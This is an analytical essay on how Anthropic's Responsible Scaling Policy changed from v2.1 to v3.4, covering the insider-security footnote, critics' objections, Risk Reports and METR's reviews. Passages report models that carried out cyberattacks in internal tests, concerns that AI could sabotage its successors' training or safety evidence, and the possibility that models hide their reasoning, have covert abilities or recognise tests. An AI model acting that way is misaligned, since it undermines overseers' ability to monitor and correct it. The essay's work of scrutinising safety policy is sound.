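CBRN-4 is fairly concrete: a model crosses it if it can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. The employee named AI R&D-4 as the other threshold, but that required no more than ASL-3 security, and the threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5. Someone in the discussion pointed this out, and worried that a model could therefore reach AI R&D-4 without triggering any new protection against misuse. The employee agreed that the terminology was confusing but denied that Anthropic had simply dropped ASL-4. Lovely replied that he had meant only that the promise had changed.

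A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a possible technical defence: if Anthropic applied ASL-3 only as a precaution, perhaps Opus 4 never "reached" ASL-3 and the old promise never applied. This defence probably fails. The 2023 deadline depended on a model triggering the ASL-3 tests, which Anthropic meant to be triggered well before a model was dangerous. Two years later, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so the model would very likely have triggered those tests.

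Not everyone thought the episode mattered much. One LessWrong reader asked whether the 2023 text had been a binding commitment or just the best plan at the time, and was told that Anthropic had used the word "commit". Someone else called the change itself "small potatoes" next to what other leading labs had recently done, and said the trouble was that a commitment isn't worth much if the company can change it.

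### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic was more open about v2.2. On its web page, it called the update "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but it also stated the new rule next to the old one and published a redline.

The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard covers. Under v2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which suggests something like a capable employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Under v2.2, Anthropic promises robust controls only against "basic" insiders and excludes every "sophisticated" insider, as well as anyone a state has compromised.

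The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. The definition ignores skill, so a researcher who knows nothing about hacking is sophisticated if their job lets them request access. The wording also matches the two-person approval system, under which staff request access that later expires. If the footnote refers to those requests, everyone eligible to use that system now falls outside the standard, which still covers the employees least able to steal a model.

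Anthropic still guarded against the others. The approval system and the data cap both hinder a dishonest researcher, and in its May 22 announcement Anthropic promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats". But it removed the obligation to guard against them, so it would still comply with the RSP if those controls turned out to be too weak to stop a researcher.

### Greenblatt's objections

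Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change on May 23. He welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that the company could meet it.

He doubted that the revision was minor, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many employees the change exempts or explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that the exemption covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff.

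The exemption might also weaken the protection against outsiders. Criminal gangs usually get in by taking over an employee's account, so Greenblatt was sceptical that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised crime without also being protected against the employees whose accounts the gangs would use. This is a strong point, though the two-person rule partly addresses it, since one hijacked account isn't enough to reach the weights. Greenblatt also worried about how staff would report weak security. The easiest way for security-minded staff to judge the company's defences is to ask themselves how they would steal the model, but once the policy no longer promises to stop them, finding an easy way to do it isn't evidence of a policy breach that they could report.

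Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic might have been violating its own policy until May 14. The RSP requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic can't rule out that a model needs it, and he asked why the company would change the standard eight days before the release if its defences already met the old one. He also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company covered for a few days. It might also have decided only after May 14 that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, though he thought delaying the decision until the standard had dropped would be especially bad.

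Anthropic's published dates don't settle the matter. The company says it decided to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 sometime in the run-up to the release. The suspicion is reasonable, but only the timing supports it.

Greenblatt guessed that the models of the day would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year without any safeguards, and he didn't think a temporary dip in security for Opus 4 was a very big deal. He also thought that most other companies had worse policies, and that models from OpenAI and Google were about as likely to need ASL-3 protections and had much weaker ones. His main concern was that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust. Lovely thought this change was a bigger retreat than the one he had reported.

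### Do Anthropic's reasons hold up?

Anthropic set out its reasons in the changelog, one for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security.

For weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft add little to the total. The claim about likelihood is plausible. Anyone who finds a jailbreak posted online could use it, while a rogue employee needs a motive, has to get past a colleague and the data cap, and might pass the model to only one group. Greenblatt disagreed with the overall justification but had some sympathy with this part.

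The argument is weaker on what happens after a theft. A single thief can publish the weights to everyone, so the number of people who could steal them matters less than the number who end up with them. Anthropic expects to patch a jailbreak within days to weeks, but nobody can recall a leaked model. Greenblatt made a related point: as models grow more valuable, people will steal them for reasons unrelated to weapons, and the copies may spread anyway. Anthropic's report on the new protections also described theft as a way to get the "persistent and unfettered access" that its weapons scenarios depend on. And if theft adds so little to the weapons risk, it is unclear why the weapons threshold should require a standard against theft.

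Anthropic argued that the scenarios behind AI R&D-4 mostly involve a model sabotaging the company from inside rather than theft, and that strict rules about who can copy the weights don't prevent sabotage. That is a good reason to require a written case about the model's goals, as the policy also does at that threshold, but it doesn't justify ignoring theft. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would speed up the work of whoever stole it, including a rival with no safety policy, and Anthropic had justified the threshold in 2024 partly by the risk of rapid and unpredictable progress in AI.

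Greenblatt added that ASL-3 security has to suffice for every model from AI R&D-4 until AI R&D-5 triggers the stronger standard. He estimated that AI might by then be speeding up research about fivefold. He thought AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security immediately.

Anthropic's reason for the change at the weapons threshold was defensible, but it relied too heavily on the small number of possible thieves. Its reason for the change at the AI research threshold was poor, but Opus 4 hadn't reached that threshold, so only the weapons argument affected a model at the time.

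### Are data-centre staff insiders?

The footnote caused another argument in November 2025. On the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic a version of it a month or two earlier.

Habryka's argument starts from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 standard covers, which includes "corporate espionage teams". Amazon and Google offer Claude through their cloud services in many regions, so copies of the weights must sit in many of their data centres, and Microsoft's would now join them. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic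 had itself published a paper on securing machines against attackers with physical access, and most of the measures it described weren't yet standard in data centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating the RSP, although he didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys Claude, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka reported that Clinton later told him, very briefly, that the May 14 revision dealt with his concern.

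Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, also pointed to that revision. He read the scenario as out of scope because the people in it were insiders, and he cited a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported this. He also doubted that these companies keep teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three had a team capable of this, and about 6% likely that any of them would think a theft worth the risk within a year.

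Habryka objected that none of the 5 to 15 people he had asked took "insider" to include another company's staff. As he understood Karnofsky's reading, it would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. That reading would also allow Anthropic to give its weights to a rival's chief executive without breaching its policy.

The text supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees" and covered other companies' premises in a separate requirement, under which it must document how models there will meet the same criteria. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed protection against insider threats among the controls that partners themselves must have.

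Karnofsky's position shifted during the exchange. He said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with *authorised* access to the weights, and that he had asked around but still didn't know why the footnote referred to systems that process them. On this narrower reading, data-centre staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights count as attackers whom Anthropic must stop. He had the impression that it did stop them, but said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details.

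Another commenter described Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no administrator account that can reach customers' data, and cited a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. The commenters didn't settle the question of cloud security, and outsiders can't, because the contracts and detailed controls are private.

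Karnofsky wrote that his main worry at this level of capability was individual terrorists or small groups, and that security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers" was enough to contain the threat. In the RSP, Anthropic describes the *ASL-2* Security Standard in almost the same words, saying it can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". If he was right, the ASL-3 standard was always stricter than the weapons threat required, and the May revision removed part of the excess.

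Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. He added that the exchange had helped persuade him that the RSP shouldn't go into this much detail. The next version, v3.0, came out three months later.

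## What did version 3.0 remove, keep and add?

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is the less detailed rulebook that Karnofsky, who led the work on it, had argued for. It omits v2.2's list of the attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard covers, along with the footnote on insiders that Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed about. Anthropic also changed the policy's purpose, replacing its promise to keep the risk from its models at acceptable levels with the aim of making sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs to the world at large.

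Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do, and moves most of the demanding measures into the second category.

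### What Anthropic removed

The biggest loss is the pause commitment. Anthropic dropped the whole sequence of stopgaps, withdrawal and halted training, along with the exercises it had promised to run to prepare for a pause. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it broke the promises it still makes unconditionally. Five weeks later, in v3.1, Anthropic added only that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

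Version 3.0 removed the rule that Anthropic treats a threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise, which had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic now promises to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and the strictest provisions apply only once it "determines" or "concludes" that a model is dangerous enough. As a result, uncertainty mostly no longer leads to more protection. Anthropic also dropped the schedule for full tests.

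Version 3.0 also removed the escalating ASL tiers. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe its protections for existing models. In Appendix B, it argues that a specific list of controls for future models is "overly rigid", and that it is better to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities and now does so for one, although it had never clearly defined ASL-4.

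The security part of ASL-4 was fairly clear. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic had promised in v2.2 at least enough protection to stop states from stealing the weights. Williams and Freund equate this with Security Level 4 (SL4) on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In v3.0, SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, except that developers and governments needn't guard against one another if they have all joined a credible safety regime. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky thinks the next level, SL5, isn't currently possible.

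Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with the commitment to keep assessing what its models could do in cyberattacks. It gave no reason. Williams and Freund guess that it no longer thinks these risks are likely to cause a catastrophe. The cyber commitment had no threshold, but it did require Anthropic to test its models and document any notable results. The timing looks awkward in retrospect, because in April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically.

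Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise in v2.2 to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Neither GovAI's list nor the changelog includes this deletion. The quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires may include some of the same information.

### What it kept

Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, bug bounties, and "a number of noteworthy security controls". That last phrase replaces about two pages of v2.2 on audits, monitoring, staffing, and the software and hardware supply chain. The controls may not have changed, but outsiders now have much less to check them against.

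Version 3.0 kept most of the governance rules, including the yearly outside check on procedure and the limits on non-disparagement agreements. Staff who report violations can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board now gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. Regular-clearance staff were also to see complete Risk Reports, instead of the summaries most of them got before.

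In exchange, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get less advance notice. Under v2.2 they saw the evidence on a model before Anthropic released it. Under v3.0 they receive each Risk Report after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Anthropic can release a new model between reports.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Where v2.2 had thresholds with required safeguards, v3.0 has a table of four thresholds with two columns of safeguards. In condensed form:

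| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do whatever rivals do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons: help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 |
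| High-stakes sabotage by an AI system that a company relies on heavily | Describe abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the system won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research, above all in AI | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of safeguards, Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers top states, malicious insiders and the AI's own goals |

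In the table, the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations widens as the models get more dangerous. In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. In the last, it says it can't guarantee how safe AI of that kind would be, and most of what it offers is work it has yet to do. The recommendation in that row is very demanding and calls for limits on the use of a company's models that even its chief executive can't get around.

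Every recommendation depends on the developer making a "strong argument", and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It would like third parties to judge these arguments, preferably under national rules harmonised across countries.

Version 3.0 added sabotage as a category. Anthropic is worried that AI systems that do much of the work inside AI companies could tamper with how their successors are trained, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The category partly replaces a requirement in v2.2 that Anthropic write a case about a model's own goals once the model could do a junior researcher's job. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published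 a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, v3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to write the case.

### When would Appendix A force a delay?

Anthropic's only remaining promises to delay anything are in Appendix A, a one-page table of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table replaces the competitor clause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

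The scenario Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead" applies if the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For now, a model reaches this threshold, the highest in the policy, if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, for example because a rival has caught up.

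A lead like that would be hard to confirm. Developers use their best models internally before outsiders hear of them. Anthropic did this with a model it calls Model 2, which it disclosed only in August 2026, and a competitor could easily do the same. The commitment requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, so if Anthropic isn't sure, it doesn't have to wait.

Anthropic would also have to delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or one on the way, could make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic could match or exceed their overall level of protection, as best it can judge. The commitment would not apply if even one of these competitors could not make that argument. Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, so this rule would delay it only if that expectation proved wrong.

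Neither scenario covers the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which several companies are close together and at least one is reckless. In that case, Anthropic can go ahead. If it believes the industry is imposing a high level of risk and defends its decision partly by comparing itself with others, its Risk Report must set out what it knows about its competitors, what it gains by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto, which it has almost nowhere else in the policy, but Anthropic didn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role.

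In the remaining scenario, "general upleveling", Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a safeguard that reduces risk significantly better than its own, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match or beat that safeguard. The scenario applies to every model, whatever its abilities, so it may well come up more often than the other two. But Anthropic says it won't necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund think the commitment supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it.

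The lead scenario may not stay hypothetical. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported from the amended prospectus that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. v3.0 uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model, although Anthropic has since amended the wording. At the end of that month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It did so to make sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

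### When is outside review compulsory?

Anthropic says in v3.0 that it will work towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports, but it requires review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the missing material would matter to a reasonable safety researcher and readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully tell whether they agree with the conclusions.

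This trigger is very narrow. For now, Anthropic judges whether a model is highly capable only by its effect on AI research. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help someone design a new kind of pathogen therefore needs no outside review, unless the model could also double the pace of AI progress. An unredacted report on a model that could double the pace wouldn't need review either. The table of thresholds lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for automated research without mentioning redactions, but Anthropic describes that column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

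Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. The rule on redactions is better because any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the Trust can find that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic also said that many employees would see the full text and could object if the public version hid too much. Two months later, in v3.2, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review. If the Trust uses this power, reviews could happen in considerably more cases.

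When a review takes place, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, with only legally necessary redactions, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers must say whether they agree with the stated reasons for the public redactions, and whether any hidden material bears on their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost, but Anthropic promises not to restrict what they publish otherwise.

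### What the Roadmap has produced

The Frontier Safety Roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Its goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. The company hopes the goals will push teams to do work that conflicts with commercial priorities, and it counts the same effect among the earlier policy's successes.

Anthropic announced the first results on April 2, 2026, just over five weeks after v3.0 took effect. It had met two goals by launching its planned "moonshot" projects, which look for unconventional ways to secure its systems against the best-resourced attackers, and by finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to meet because they involved only starting projects and writing a report. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed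 goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

The goal Anthropic met in October was harder. It called for an internal system that finds jailbreaks as well as the company's outside testers do. In February, Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the goal and called it a research problem on which progress was hard to predict. It later compared its automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, and judged that the system met the goal.

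That is an achievement if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic both designed and scored it. Williams and Freund had raised this objection in March, that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have made some firmer promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

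When Anthropic updated the Roadmap on October 19, it added a goal related to what the pause commitment used to cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic reasons that rules to stop the deployment of dangerous models may not be enough unless something also governs the speed of research.

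### What the Risk Reports have disclosed

Before v3.0, Anthropic mostly described its models' risks in system cards, documents it publishes with each new model. A Risk Report covers all its public models at once, along with any internal model that it thinks poses significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and disclose where its safety practices fell short of what it had previously described. Williams and Freund were rather negative about v3.0 at first, but became more positive partly because the reports cover internal models. They knew of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

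Anthropic has published two of these reports. The first appeared in February 2026 and was more than a hundred pages long, with at least one appendix fully redacted by Anthropic. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, came out on August 14, about ten days before the six-month limit, counting from the date v3.0 took effect.

In April Anthropic also published a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview, as v3.0 requires for a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It acknowledged errors that it thought posed no significant danger with this model but showed a standard of rigour too low for more capable ones. It said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

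In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent security incidents. SiliconANGLE reported that in these incidents three of Anthropic's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from the policy as a separate danger in February, but they still counted as evidence about how the models behave.

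The August Risk Report also gave the public its first account of Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. The company had no plan to release it, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that Anthropic wasn't slowing development in general. Without the report, outsiders might have learned little about the model, which was already helping to build its successors.

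Some of the disclosures were embarrassing. Anthropic revealed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity side of the report, this led Anthropic to revise its past rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. To have lasted that long by mid-August, the gap must have opened by September 2025, when v2.2 and its detailed ASL-3 standards were still in force, so the stricter text did not prevent the lapse or bring it to light.

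In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discussed several other admissions by Anthropic. The company had let grading during training affect the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is planning. It had trained on examples of misaligned behaviour during a production run. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports, and I am inclined to agree.

 

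### What METR concluded

METR reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report. Version 3.0 didn't require this review, because Anthropic hadn't found Claude Opus 4.6 or any earlier model to be highly capable. Anthropic had argued that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated one with the same finding, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

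In October METR examined the August report's section on misalignment. Anthropic had based its argument there on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up already, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from milder kinds. Anthropic also listed the argument's weak points. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

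In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on METR's site on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

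In its v3.0 recommendations, Anthropic allowed for this kind of safety case, saying that an argument about sabotage could at first be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models can't do. But such an argument gets weaker with each new model, and Anthropic was already using a stronger model heavily inside the company. If METR is right, the low rating will last only as long as the models' limitations do, unless the safeguards improve.

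Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, which is more control than v3.0 allows it over a compulsory review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft. METR expected different terms for later work.

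METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But it reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

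In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

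## How did versions 3.1 to 3.4 redefine the thresholds, and what happened when one was met?

Anthropic amended v3.0 four times between April and July 2026, and two of the amendments redefined the AI research threshold. That definition matters more than the others because it also determines which models count as "highly capable" under Appendix A and the rule on outside review. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold.

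### Five wordings in 21 months

Since 2024, Anthropic has tied the threshold to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but it has changed what it measures and what it compares the result with.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Pace for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| v2.0, October 2024 | A model that can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, or one that causes about 1,000x effective scaling in a year | 2018–2024, about 35x a year |
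| v2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, now separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | 2018–2024 |
| v3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress into one | 2018–2024 |
| v3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or a doubled rate of progress in aggregate capabilities that plausibly owes a lot to automation | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
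| v3.4, July 2026 | The same two tests, slightly reworded | That pace, and also the fastest extended pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI |

The March 2025 split made the junior-researcher test, AI R&D-4, an early stage before the acceleration threshold, AI R&D-5. In February, v3.0 dropped the early stage and kept only a version of the acceleration threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements, a description that also fits AI R&D-4.

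The v3.0 wording, "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", was ambiguous. It could mean that models improve twice as fast overall, or that each researcher gets twice as much done. After readers pointed this out, Anthropic specified in v3.1 that it meant overall improvement.

Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of the April edits significantly changed the policy's substance, but conceded in the changelog that the new definition "involves some substantive changes" to make it better reflect the company's intent. The changelog is more accurate, because Anthropic not only ruled out the productivity reading but also replaced a historical pace with an estimate of what the pace would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

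### Why doubling means 81x

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which v3.4 repeats, defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. Yearly gains multiply, so two years' progress is the yearly gain squared. In Anthropic's example, computing grows 3x in a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient, for a total gain of 9x. Two such years give 81x, so a company that achieves 81x in one year has doubled its pace. A gain of 18x is only about 1.3 years of progress.

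The 1,000x in v2.0 comes from the same calculation with 35x as the starting number, so Anthropic didn't lower the threshold from 1,000x to 81x. The 9x is an illustration, and it omits the roughly 3x a year that Anthropic credited in 2024 to improvements made after the main training run. Without those improvements, the 2024 estimate drops from 35x to about 12x, which is fairly close to 9x. The newer policy text gives only the example and no figure for the real baseline, so outsiders can't check a claim against it as they could with 35x a year.

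Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress does not by itself double the pace of overall progress. If AI raises the yearly gain from algorithms from 3x to 9x while computing keeps growing 3x, the total gain is 27x, or a year and a half of baseline progress. To reach 81x, or two years of baseline progress, algorithms would have to improve 27x in the year, three times their normal pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root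 of researchers' output, so output has to rise roughly 4x to 9x. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra guessed that sustaining the doubled pace now takes about 10x, but stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff had informally estimated their own speedup at about 12x.

If the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity, a 2x speedup would have met it. Under the definition Anthropic chose in April, the necessary speedup may be several times larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average 8x as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Shipping code isn't the same as doing research, but if the threshold had been based on productivity, Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that it was still below it.

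### What if AI only keeps progress from slowing?

In July Anthropic addressed a case that the April wording had left open. For example, progress might have long run at 9x a year, and chip shortages and harder problems would now cut it to 3x, but AI tools bring it back up to 9x. AI has then tripled the yearly gain, but in the footnote's terms it has doubled the pace, because two years of progress at 3x also give a 9x gain.

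Under v3.1, Anthropic would compare the 9x with the 3x it would expect without AI, and would probably find that it had met the threshold. Under v3.4, it must also compare the 9x with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. That pace was already 9x, and doubling it would require 81x, so the threshold isn't met.

Anthropic explained that in such a case there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that keeps speeding up, but it admitted that this had proven difficult to define. The new wording makes sense as a test for such a loop, because a loop that only offsets a slowdown doesn't accelerate progress.

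Another danger is that a company may lose track of what its models are doing, even if the overall pace of progress never rises. In the example, AI supplies half of all progress, one 3x step out of two, so the company relies on its models to build their successors. Zinner reported that Anthropic warned investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of this problem, but under it Anthropic promises mainly to describe the risk in its reports.

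The July wording (v3.4) is strictly harder to meet than the April wording (v3.1), because it requires the pace to double on both comparisons instead of just one. The condition about the future is also stricter, since v3.1 required only that a continuing trend "could lead" to greater acceleration and v3.4 requires that this seem likely. The higher threshold makes the policy looser, because the consequences of crossing it now come later or not at all. The change took effect on July 8, and according to METR, it was already plausible a week later that Anthropic had crossed the new threshold too.

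### The other amendments

Anthropic tightened the policy in April with v3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The Trust has some standing to use these powers because it generally elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the authorised board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, a review requested by the Trust may be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers thought.

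The May amendment, v3.3, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to get and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now a model crosses it by being able to stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design an agent and carry the plan through to release, when with only the AI models of 2023 the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

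The revision lowered the level of harm required, so weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 now count, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But it also raised what the model must be able to do, from giving significant help to replacing a top specialist across the whole project, and this change probably matters more. A model that saved an expert team several months on one difficult step might have met the old definition but wouldn't meet the new one. Anthropic said the revision was meant to follow the threat it worries about more closely, which is a fair description if a shortage of specialists is what holds attackers back.

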